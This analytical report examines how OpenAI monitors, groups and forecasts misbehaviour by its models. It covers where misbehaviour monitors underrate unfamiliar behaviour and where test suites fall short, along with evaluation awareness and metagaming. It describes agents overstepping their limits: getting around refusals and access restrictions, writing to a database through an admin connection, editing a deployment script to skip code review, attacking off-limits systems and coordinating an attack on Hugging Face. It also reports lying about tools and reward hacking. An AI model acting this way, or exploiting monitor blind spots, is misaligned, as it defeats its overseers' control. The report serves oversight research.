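The closest published test of the assumption involves a different system, a monitor that rates misbehaviour by OpenAI's internal coding agents on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Its instructions describe the known types of misbehaviour and include a catch-all category for anything else. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 system card how well it worked.

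In tests on known misbehaviour, the monitor caught all the cases in one collection of sabotage attempts by coding agents and 99.1% in another. OpenAI also ran it 10 times on each of 21 real transcripts from inside the company that people had rated as severity 3, and tested it on 63 more that people considered borderline.

To imitate a new misbehaviour, OpenAI then took cases that people had already labelled and had the monitor judge each one without a proper description of the category of misbehaviour it belonged to. In some versions, OpenAI deleted the category from the monitor's instructions completely, and in others it kept the category but cut almost all the detail.

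| Cases | Rated severity 2 or higher | Rated severity 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Clear severity 3, full instructions | – | 97.6% |
| Borderline severity 3, full instructions | 98.2% | 69% |
| Severity 3, category removed | 95% | less than half |

The monitor still detected a problem in nearly every case, but it rated more than half of those cases too low. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so a serious misbehaviour that the instructions didn't describe was more likely than not to end up among the transcripts they seldom read.

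Missing half the cases wouldn't matter much if the misses were random. If a new behaviour occurred 20 times and each case had an even chance of reaching a reviewer, the chance of missing all 20 would be about one in a million. To be as sure as before of having 10 recognised cases, a developer would need 40 expected occurrences instead of 20, so the threshold for a sample of 700,000 would rise from 2.86 to about 5.7 per 100,000.

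The misses probably aren't random, however. If a monitor underrates one case because its instructions don't explain why the behaviour is serious, it will tend to underrate other cases of that behaviour too. The published figure combines all the categories, so it can't show whether the monitor underrated about half the cases in each category or nearly all the cases in some and few in others. If the monitor misses whole categories, a larger sample won't reveal them, and the assumption of perfect recall fails for the behaviours the audit is meant to find.

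This comparison could understate or overstate the audit's ability to find unfamiliar behaviour. The audit of ChatGPT replies searches specifically for such behaviour, so it may be better at finding it than the monitor, which sorts the runs of coding agents. On the other hand, the experiment may have been too easy. The removed categories were behaviours that people had already recognised as wrong, and descriptions of related misbehaviours stayed in the instructions. A new behaviour might resemble none of those described. Somebody also had to notice the labelled cases, so they can't represent behaviours that nobody has noticed.

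In response, OpenAI started developing further monitoring stages that pick out cases rated 1 or 2 if they look new or unusual. That seems like the right place to look, because 95% of the underrated and correctly rated cases together were at level 2 or above. The added stages will have to be selective because most flagged behaviour is low-severity and people can't read all of it.

Underrating could also distort comparisons between models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding tasks. If Astra misbehaved in ways that the monitor's instructions didn't cover, some serious cases may have received a low rating and been left out of that count. This is a reason to treat the comparison with care, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong, since OpenAI may have improved the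 monitor since April.

### Grouping what the monitor flags

A developer can also find new behaviours within its existing categories. A category such as overstepping instructions could cover many kinds of act, and its overall rate might stay the same while one kind disappears and another replaces it.

In OpenAI's simulations of internal coding work, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories. Nearly all the misbehaviour was low severity. Both models reached severity 3 in 0.01% of runs, and neither reached severity 4. These rates were reassuring about severe misbehaviour, but OpenAI couldn't tell from them what GPT-5.5 was doing differently.

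The company grouped the flagged runs by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. Using both helps because an action is often wrong only in a particular situation. For example, it is normal for a coding agent to edit code and for a programmer to ask questions about code, but an agent that changes files when the programmer only asked a question has overstepped. Grouping by action alone would put this run among thousands of ordinary edits.

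After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. Several groups grew significantly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. In one, the model acted when the user was only asking questions. In others, it treated existing work as its own or ignored the user's limits on the kinds of code changes it could make. These descriptions are specific enough to guide a new test or a change in training, unlike a small rise in a broad category.

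About one flag in seven didn't fit any of the groups. Some of these were probably monitor errors or isolated oddities. But a new behaviour that has occurred only a few times would probably be among them too, because the groups describe recurring patterns.

Grouping similar flags may partly make up for the monitor's tendency to underrate unfamiliar behaviour. Most of the difference OpenAI was investigating was low-severity, so the groups must have included many flags below level 3. If the monitor rates a serious new behaviour 2 each time, any single case is unlikely to reach a reviewer, but 50 similar cases could form a group that a reviewer would examine. Grouping can't help with runs the monitor never flags, so OpenAI's statement that it found no novel severe misalignment in GPT-5.5 still depends on what the monitor could detect.

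### Following the user's reaction

Users sometimes notice a failure that no monitor was designed to detect, and their next message often shows it. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used these reactions to choose which past ChatGPT conversations to examine. The conversations came from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data.

A reasoning model judges conversations without being given a list of failures to look for. It first looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. It supports its diagnosis with quotations. Finally, models group and summarise the diagnoses to reveal patterns.

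Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A worsening mood is therefore a helpful but weak clue. If, say, 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of those with a worsening mood would, and the remaining 98% would be false leads. People get upset for many reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so the judge has to do most of the filtering.

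Some of Sheahan's examples would be very hard to find from a single reply. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant or providing a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data had gone. The code alone might have looked like a reasonable answer, and only the user's next message revealed the damage. In another example, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the obvious next step instead of doing it. A grader that labels only the last reply could easily label it as harmless.

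The link between the user's mood and the failure can also be accidental. One user wanted help rewriting a message asking someone for a gift card, in what may have been a romance scam. The judge picked out the conversation because the distress in the drafts suggested that the user might be distressed. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch. The same request from a calm user might have gone unnoticed.

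Sheahan tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and red-teaming examples, in which human experts had rated how serious each problem was. GPT-5 found real problems and rated their severity more accurately than the older model o3, which did better than o1. This suggests that the method will improve as models do. Problems are rarer in ordinary traffic than in this mixture, so a judge would raise more false alarms there for each real problem it found.

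The judges also compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using only the text of conversations. They found, for instance, that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had a less colloquial tone, which matched what users had said publicly. This is a sensible check that the judges respond to real differences, but OpenAI already knew about these differences. Several of the individual examples also belong to familiar types, such as false promises of background work, so the published results illustrate the search but are weaker evidence that it finds unknown categories of misbehaviour.

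Unlike the audit of simulated replies, this method works only after a model's release, because it relies on users' reactions and a simulation has no user to be annoyed by the reply. By the time a reaction reveals a failure, at least one person has already experienced it. OpenAI can then write a grader for the failure and look for it in the simulation of the next model.

The method is also poor at finding failures that users enjoy. A search that starts from signs that a user's mood is worsening would have missed many conversations with the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025, at least until the flattery got someone into trouble.

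## When the simulation and the test suite disagree, which is right?

The test suite and the simulation can each be used to forecast how common a known misbehaviour will be after release, and real traffic then shows which forecast was better. Williams and colleagues compared the two for nine kinds of forbidden content and three changes of model: GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. In eight of the 27 cases, forecasts from the simulation and from the test suite, Challenging Prompts, differed on whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. The simulation was right in six of the eight, but in three of those six the test suite predicted no direction. How often each misbehaviour would occur was harder to predict. The simulation's advantage over the test suite was less certain there, and it didn't reliably beat the assumption that nothing would change.

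Challenging Prompts is a fairly strong rival. Its prompts come from real conversations, so one might expect it to predict real use at least as well as a test with invented prompts. It is also the rival that matters in practice, because OpenAI said in June 2026 that it was using Challenging Prompts results for system cards and launch decisions. In September, OpenAI was still citing results on challenging production requests as evidence that GPT-6 Astra was safer than its predecessor.

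### Predicting a rise or a fall

Williams and colleagues predict the direction of change from Challenging Prompts by checking whether the new model fails more or fewer of the prompts than the old one. For the simulation, they compare the two models' simulated rates. Any difference, however small, counts as a prediction.

The analysis gives most weight to large changes, where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Of the 27 changes, 13 were that large.

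| Change of model | Large changes: simulation right | Large changes: test right | All changes: simulation right | All changes: test right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Total | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation's best-known result, 92%, comes from correctly predicting 12 of 13 large changes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it as the share of error trends predicted correctly, without mentioning that it covers only large changes. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right 74% of the time and the test suite 59%. The 92% also pools three releases, and GPT-5.4 was the only one for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results. For GPT-5.4, each method was right on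 seven of nine categories.

Neither method did much better than guessing on the 14 smaller changes, where the simulation was right eight times and the test nine. Some of these changes were so small that their direction means little. For example, unsafe help with self-harm fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5.

The gap on large changes comes from five cases, three about extremism and two about violent wrongdoing. In the extremism cases, every model passed every test prompt, so the test showed a tie, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. That is defensible, because a test that always shows zero failures gives a developer no warning. Without the ties, the gap is much smaller: the test was right in seven of 10 large changes and the simulation in nine of the same 10.

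When the two methods agreed on the direction of change, they were right in 14 of 19 cases, so agreement is only somewhat reassuring. Before GPT-5.2's release, the simulation would have shown improvement in all nine categories and the test suite in eight, with a tie on extremism, but three of the nine got worse in real use.

### Four categories in detail

Extremism had the largest relative change in the data. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the real rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly predicted a rise, from 0.7 to 1.3, but in a sample of 200,000 replies that is about one extra case. Its two other correct predictions about extremism also depend on a difference of about one case each. A single reply labelled differently could have removed or reversed any of the three, so these cases are weak evidence for the simulation, though they clearly show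 a weakness in the test.

The evidence on violent wrongdoing is better. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a fall from 26.2 to 15.9, very close to the real figures. Failures on Challenging Prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, which counts as predicting a rise.

However, few readers of the test results would have expected one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 system card described the model as generally on par with GPT-5.2 and singled out only two statistically significant changes, improvements on non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm. The rates of both fell in real use, but by less than a factor of 1.5. On this reading, the test made no false prediction about violent wrongdoing, but it also gave no clear sign of any of the four large changes that came with GPT-5.4, in extremism, hate, violent wrongdoing and sexual content involving minors.

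Both the test and the simulation wrongly showed GPT-5.2 improving on sexual content. The real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies, while the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8. This was the simulation's only miss among the 13 large changes, but a serious one because sexual content is the most common of the nine categories. A developer who used both methods would have been more confident in the wrong answer than one who used either alone.

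Emotional reliance isn't among the nine, because Challenging Prompts doesn't cover it. In OpenAI's separate test with a simulated user, GPT-5.4 failed 1.5% of the time, compared with 4.7% for GPT-5.2. The simulation forecast a rate of 10.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, slightly below GPT-5.2's real rate of 12.6. After release, GPT-5.4's real rate was 32.1. Here too, a test and the simulation both pointed to an improvement, but the behaviour became about two and a half times as common.

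### Large changes are known only afterwards

Before a release, a developer can see how large a change each method predicts, but not which rates will actually change by a factor of 1.5. The published rates make it possible to repeat the count using only the cases in which a method predicted a change of at least 1.5×.

The simulation predicted a change in 12 of the 27 cases and had the direction right in 10 of them (83%). Challenging Prompts predicted a change in 17 and had the direction right in 13 (76%). The simulation is still more accurate, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 92% and 54%. This count excludes the extremism ties in Challenging Prompts because a tie predicts no change.

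The published comparison may overstate the test's accuracy, because some of the test scores it relies on have since changed. Williams and colleagues used the scores in the GPT-5.4 card. Seven weeks later, in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gave the same scores for GPT-5.4 but different ones for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's reported failure rate rose from 2.1% to 7.3% on hate and from 0.9% to 5.2% on sexual content involving minors. GPT-5.4's rates were 5.7% and 3.4%. With the original scores, GPT-5.4 looked worse than GPT-5.2 in both categories, as it was in real use. With the revised scores, it looked better in both, and the test would have correctly predicted the direction of only five of the 13 large changes.

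OpenAI says that its scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and that results vary somewhat between runs. Some of the difference may therefore reflect real updates to GPT-5.2. Either way, whether a new model looks better or worse than an older one on Challenging Prompts can depend on when the older model was tested.

### Turning a test score into a rate

Knowing whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common is often not enough. If it is going to double, it matters whether it goes from one case in a million to two or from one in a thousand to two. The simulation gives a rate directly, but Williams and colleagues had to convert the Challenging Prompts score into a rate because OpenAI chose those prompts for their difficulty.

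They did this by looking at how test scores and real rates had gone together for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

The slope α describes how strongly the real rate follows the test score. If α is 1, doubling the test failures doubles the expected real rate, and if α is 0, the test score makes no difference. The team put GPT-5.4's test score into the equation to predict its real rate. Each line was fitted to only three points, one for each earlier model.

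Non-violent wrongdoing shows how this can fail. The three earlier models had failed 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% of the test prompts, and their real rates were 31.0, 23.6 and 13.2 per 100,000. On a log-log scale, the line through these points has a slope of about 0.8. GPT-5.4 then failed none of the prompts. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added half a failure, the same smoothing they used in the simulation.

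Suppose the category has 300 prompts. Half a failure in 301 is about 0.17%, or roughly 46 times lower than GPT-5.2's test failure rate. With a slope of 0.8, the line gives an estimated real rate about 21 times lower. The line's estimate for GPT-5.2 is about 16 per 100,000, so its estimate for GPT-5.4 is about 0.7, which matches the paper's figure, while the real rate was 11.4.

The calculation extrapolates the line far beyond the scores used to fit it, and the result depends heavily on the half-failure that the smoothing added. If GPT-5.4 had failed a single prompt, the estimate would have been about 1.8. The earlier scores are also unstable. The GPT-5.4 card lists failure rates on non-violent wrongdoing of 16.3% for GPT-5.1 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2, but the GPT-5.5 card lists them as 1.0% and 0.7%. Compared with the newer scores, GPT-5.4's failure rate of zero would hardly be an improvement.

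The line for sexual content has a slope of about −1 because, among the three earlier models, those that did better on the test did worse in real use. GPT-5.4 failed more of the prompts than GPT-5.2, which correctly indicated a rise. But the downward slope converted the worse score into a lower predicted rate, 53.9 per 100,000, when the real rate was 110.2. The line for violent wrongdoing also slopes downwards. For extremism, all three earlier models had scored zero, and a smoothed zero depends only on the number of prompts in the test, so that line contains no information about the models.

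The table compares the results for GPT-5.4 with the real rates, all per 100,000 replies. The last column shows the real rate for GPT-5.2.

| Category | Real rate | Simulation | Converted test score | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
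| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The simulation came closer than the converted test score in six of the nine categories, including all four with large changes. The test did better on harassment and self-harm, and slightly better on graphic violence.

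A developer wouldn't normally convert test scores this way, so some of these errors come from the conversion rather than the test. But the table does show that Challenging Prompts can't easily be used to estimate rates, at least not with only three earlier models to learn from.

### Assuming that nothing will change

Williams and colleagues used the last column of the table as a second baseline forecast, in which a developer assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. This forecast requires no simulation and covers all 20 tracked categories.

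The assumption that rates would not change was the harder baseline to beat. The researchers measure accuracy by multiplicative error, the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of either 5 or 20 is off by 2× if the real rate is 10. According to OpenAI, the simulation's median error over all its forecasts was 1.5×, but for GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5× for both the simulation and the no-change assumption. The simulation was within a factor of two in 15 of the 20 categories, and the no-change assumption in 13. The simulation's worst error was 21×, compared with about 5× for the no-change assumption.

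The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of category and release. Any forecast that gets the large differences between categories roughly right will correlate well with the real rates, even if it can't predict how a new model will differ from the last. In GPT-5.4's traffic, for example, fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as extremism.

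The simulation looked better where rates changed more. In the 11 categories where rates changed by at least 1.5× between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, it predicted more accurately than the no-change assumption in eight and less accurately for emotional reliance, replies that reinforce delusional beliefs, and calculator hacking. It was more accurate in only three of the other nine categories. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a bias in the simulation, which matters most where rates changed little.

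Choosing only categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5× puts the no-change assumption at a disadvantage, since it is off by at least that much in every one. The choice still makes sense for a safety team, which cares most about the behaviours that got much worse. But the team has to decide before release whether to believe a forecast that differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5× in eight categories. The forecast was closer than the old rate to GPT-5.4's real rate in four (lying about tools, confirmation hacking, evaluation awareness and violent wrongdoing) and further away in the other four (harassment, fabricated facts, calculator hacking and claims of real-world experience).

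When the simulation works, it can catch changes that other methods miss. As described earlier, it forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Nobody could have predicted that rise from the old rate, and Challenging Prompts doesn't cover the behaviour.

### How the forecasts were scored

Multiplicative error is easy to understand, but Williams and colleagues found it poorly suited to statistical tests. For those they used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. If a forecast gives each reply a probability p of showing the misbehaviour, and K of N real replies show it, the score per reply is

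−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. On average, forecasters score best by stating the rate they really expect. The score also accounts for chance, which matters when a category has only a few cases. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, chose a version of the same score for that reason.

Even a perfect forecast has a score above zero, so it helps to look at the extra penalty for being wrong. If the real rate is θ, then for rare behaviours the penalty is very nearly

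θ ln(θ/p) − θ + p

For non-violent wrongdoing, the converted test score was 0.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 11.4. The penalty, also per 100,000, is 11.4 × ln(11.4/0.7) − 11.4 + 0.7, or about 21. The simulation's forecast was 12.0, which has a penalty of about 0.02. For sexual content, the converted test score was 53.9 and the real rate was 110.2, so the penalty is about 22.

A 2× error in a common category adds about as much to the total as a 16× error in one that is a tenth as common. This weighting is reasonable if every bad reply matters equally, but it is less suitable if a reply that helps an extremist is far worse than one that overstates how much work the model did, because the more serious category hardly affects the total.

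To decide whether one method beat another, the researchers averaged the differences between the two methods' scores across categories. They then tested how easily chance could have produced that average. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either, so they recalculated the average with every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the differences. The p-value is the share of combinations that favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real result. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and 20 give about a million.

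### The registered results

Williams and colleagues registered two hypotheses before seeing GPT-5.4's real rates. The main one was that the simulation would be more accurate than the no-change assumption over all 20 categories, and the second was that it would be more accurate than the converted test scores over nine categories. They report the outcome at three stages because they changed the simulation after the release and corrected two mistakes after seeing the results.

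| Stage | Against no change: categories won | p | Against Challenging Prompts: categories won | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release (6 March) | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts after the pipeline update (20 April) | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Same forecasts, corrected inputs | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The main hypothesis failed at every stage. In the final analysis, the simulation beat the no-change assumption in more categories than it lost, but its average score was slightly worse.

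Three of the 20 categories largely decided this result. In the units used above, where a positive number favours the no-change assumption, fabricated facts contributed +100, calculator hacking +57 and lying about tools −97, while the total over all 20 was +65. Because the failed test depended so heavily on three behaviours, it doesn't prove that the simulation is no better than assuming no change. But OpenAI chose the test and score in advance, and the result doesn't support the claim that the simulation is better.

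The results against Challenging Prompts are less clear. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The forecasts made before release, the only ones that could have informed the release, didn't meet that threshold, but the April forecasts, which the team also registered before seeing the real rates, met it easily.

The team later fixed a programming error in how it had converted the test scores, which made Challenging Prompts perform better in the comparison. The p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047, or 24 of the 512 combinations. Because the researchers made this correction after seeing the real rates, they say the result shouldn't be called confirmatory, even though the p-value is below 0.05. If the March comparison contained the same error, its correct p-value was probably higher than 0.13.

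The other mistake was a transcription error. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was. Correcting this number accounts for essentially all of the difference between the main comparison in April and the one in the final analysis. Both corrections weakened the case for the simulation, and the researchers reported them anyway, which is a reason to trust the rest of their account. Because the test has so few categories, a correction or two can change the outcome.

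### The forecasts in the launch document

The system card for GPT-5.4 listed simulated rates for 11 categories of forbidden content, next to the rates for GPT-5.2's own replies. OpenAI had not tried such estimates as part of a launch before, and it called them a pilot. The new model looked better than the old one in eight categories. Six of those eight got worse, according to the rates Williams and colleagues later measured.

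Ten of the 11 estimates were too low. The card's estimate for hate was 20.1 per 100,000, and the real rate was 39.0. For sexual content the figures were 47.1 and 110.2, and for emotional reliance they were 9.6 and 32.1. OpenAI had expected the estimates to be too high, because other safeguards would stop some bad replies.

The card's comparison made this bias more misleading because it set simulated replies from GPT-5.4 against real replies from GPT-5.2. If the simulation undercounted, the new model would look like an improvement. Comparing simulated replies from both models, as Williams and colleagues did for their directional results and OpenAI later did for GPT-5.6 Sol, avoids much of this problem.

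OpenAI used the estimates mainly to check for alarming increases. It concluded that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in forbidden or misaligned behaviour, particularly in the most concerning categories, but didn't define "very significant". The rates of hate and emotional reliance more than doubled and the rate of extremism rose more than fivefold, but none rose by more than about 21 cases per 100,000 replies. Whether the forecast failed therefore depends on whether the increases are measured as ratios or as additional cases.

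### A false alarm about hate

So far, the real rate has been the standard for choosing between the two methods. Sometimes a developer can tell that a test is wrong just by reading the replies.

When OpenAI ran Challenging Prompts on GPT-5.5, the failure rate on hate was 13.2%, up from 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text that contained forbidden content. For example, a user might paste in an abusive comment and ask what it means. The translation is as hateful as the original, but OpenAI's policies allow the model to provide it, so these replies weren't violations.

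A simulation could contain the same error, since it also relies on graders. Checking the forecast against real traffic might not reveal it. If a grader wrongly flags translations in the simulation, it will also wrongly flag them after release, so the predicted and measured rates can agree closely while both are too high. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged replies to find this kind of error.

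In the same results, GPT-5.5 failed 7.5% of the extremism prompts, after four models in a row had failed none. OpenAI didn't blame translations or give another specific explanation, and said only that most of the declines across the categories weren't statistically significant. It never published a comparison of GPT-5.5's forecast rates with its real ones, so outsiders can't tell whether the test had finally detected a real problem or raised a second false alarm.

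## Why do the test suites miss these behaviours?

A test suite may miss a behaviour because nobody wrote a test for it, or because the test has become too easy. Some tests consist of prompts that older models failed, and many tests are much simpler than the work people give a model. Evaluation awareness can also distort results, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. This cause is the hardest to rule out, but it probably doesn't explain much of why Challenging Prompts is weak, because those prompts come from real conversations.

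### Nobody wrote a test

A developer can only write tests for failures it has thought of. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 categories OpenAI tracks, but none about the model's own conduct, so it couldn't have detected GPT-5.4's threefold rise in lying about tools.

A test suite can miss a behaviour that the developer already knows about. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while attempting difficult cybersecurity problems. OpenAI then began developing tests of unrequested contact between agents, which it described in the GPT-6 Astra system card. In one test, an agent with a browsing task can reach a simulated message board whose posts encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI had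 also noticed in internal testing that its agents communicated with other agents that the same user was running in Codex, and it said that none of its measurements captured this.

OpenAI's lists of known misbehaviours also keep growing. The company tracked six categories of misalignment in earlier simulations of internal coding work and 11 for Astra. Some of the added categories may only split older ones, but the earlier comparisons could not have counted misbehaviour in any that were new.

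### A score stuck at zero

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes it, so its score does little to distinguish between models. For example, four models in a row failed none of the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, although their real failure rates differed widely.

A model that sometimes fails can still pass every prompt in a test by chance. Suppose the test has 300 extremism prompts. A model that fails 0.1% of such prompts on average will pass all 300 about 74% of the time. If the next model fails twice as often, it will still pass them all about 55% of the time, so the developer could easily see no failures from either model and miss the change. The developer would miss an improvement too, because a measured failure rate of zero can't go any lower.

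A saturated test can still detect a large deterioration. GPT-5.5's 7.5% failure rate on the extremism prompts would be an example if that result was real. Detecting smaller changes requires a harder test. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models saturated them. It also believes that HealthBench, a public test of answers about health, is approaching the point where noise hides further progress. In its internal testing, gains on a harder version for clinicians were much better at predicting gains on other tests.

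### Prompts that older models failed

Developers often make a test harder by collecting prompts that their current models fail, but this tailors the test to those models' weaknesses. Suppose an old and a new model are given the same 100,000 messages. Each misbehaves on 100 of them, and 40 of those failures are shared. If the developer builds a test from the old model's 100 failures, the new model will fail only 40% of it. The new model will look much safer even though it misbehaves just as often, because the test leaves out its other 60 failures.

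The published scores for Challenging Prompts don't consistently favour new models. Across the 27 changes that Williams and colleagues compared, the test predicted 14 rises, 10 falls and three ties, while the real rates rose 14 times and fell 13 times. One possible reason is that many of the prompts came from failures of models older than GPT-5, which would have helped all four models. The test could still miss weaknesses specific to one of them.

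OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks shows the effect more clearly. Attacker models wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse fewer of them than Astra, and they did. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps show whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on, but these prompts still target older models.

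Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, raised a related objection to Astra's results. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, he was not encouraged to see specific misbehaviours fall from high rates to about zero. The drop suggested "whack-a-mole" to him, meaning that OpenAI may have fixed particular symptoms without changing the tendencies that produce them.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
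|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits system during a very hard cybersecurity task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Receives a flag of severity 3 or higher in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, and it says it didn't construct training tasks to target the third. If so, these results are some evidence that Astra's better behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. But in the simulated coding work, serious flags fell by only about half, a smaller drop than in any of the three tests, and flags for searching for credentials became more common. This fits Greenblatt's worry but doesn't confirm it, since the rows measure different behaviours.

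### Tests that are simpler than real work

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, but a test often isolates a single decision. The test with the automatic reviewer starts just after the reviewer has refused a request, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. In the simulation of internal coding work, Astra got around similar barriers. When a user asked it to add fake accounts to a workspace for testing, the normal route rejected its request, so it created the memberships directly in the database through an administrative connection. In another task, it rewrote a deployment script to add an exception to a rule that blocked unreviewed code.

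These examples suggest that a barrier in the middle of a long task may be a harder test than a barrier on its own. But there were only 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a test with a few hundred tasks would probably find nothing, even if it resembled real work perfectly. The evidence about length is stronger for chat, where OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards weaken over long conversations.

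Tests may also give clearer instructions than users do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. With instructions that more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. A developer who tested only the clearer wording would have seen a rate about 30 times lower.

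### Three measures of evaluation awareness

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2's real traffic, its simulated traffic and a collection of traditional tests. They used three measures:

- For evaluation detection, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a complete transcript and classified it as real use or a test.
- For stated awareness, a monitor searched the chain of thought for explicit reasoning that the model was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend.
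- For metagaming, another monitor searched the chain of thought for any reasoning about grading or oversight.

Metagaming is broader than stated awareness of being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI explain that a model can reason about oversight without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, it might follow an instruction because a monitor could catch a violation. They consider this undesirable even in real use, because the model might behave differently where it expects no monitoring.

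The traditional tests included two groups of alignment tests. One tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and the other tests for reward hacking. The rest measure ability. SWE-Bench and MonorepoBench test coding, AIME is a mathematics competition, and OpenAI-Proof QA is a private set of questions.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
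|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. When it misclassified real traffic as a test, the user was usually trying out the model informally or asking for help with school assignments, which resemble tests.

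Evaluation detection measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which is different from whether it thinks about being tested while working. The detector classified nearly every AIME transcript as a test, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in only 1.46% of them.

The 26.80% rate of stated awareness in scheming tests comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model has an opportunity to sabotage a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 43.68%. The average across the other 14 scheming tests was about 1.8%, and eight of them had no cases.

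Simulated traffic came close to real traffic on all three measures. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this comparison. In a forecast, the candidate model continues conversations that another model began, so the result may not fully apply.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

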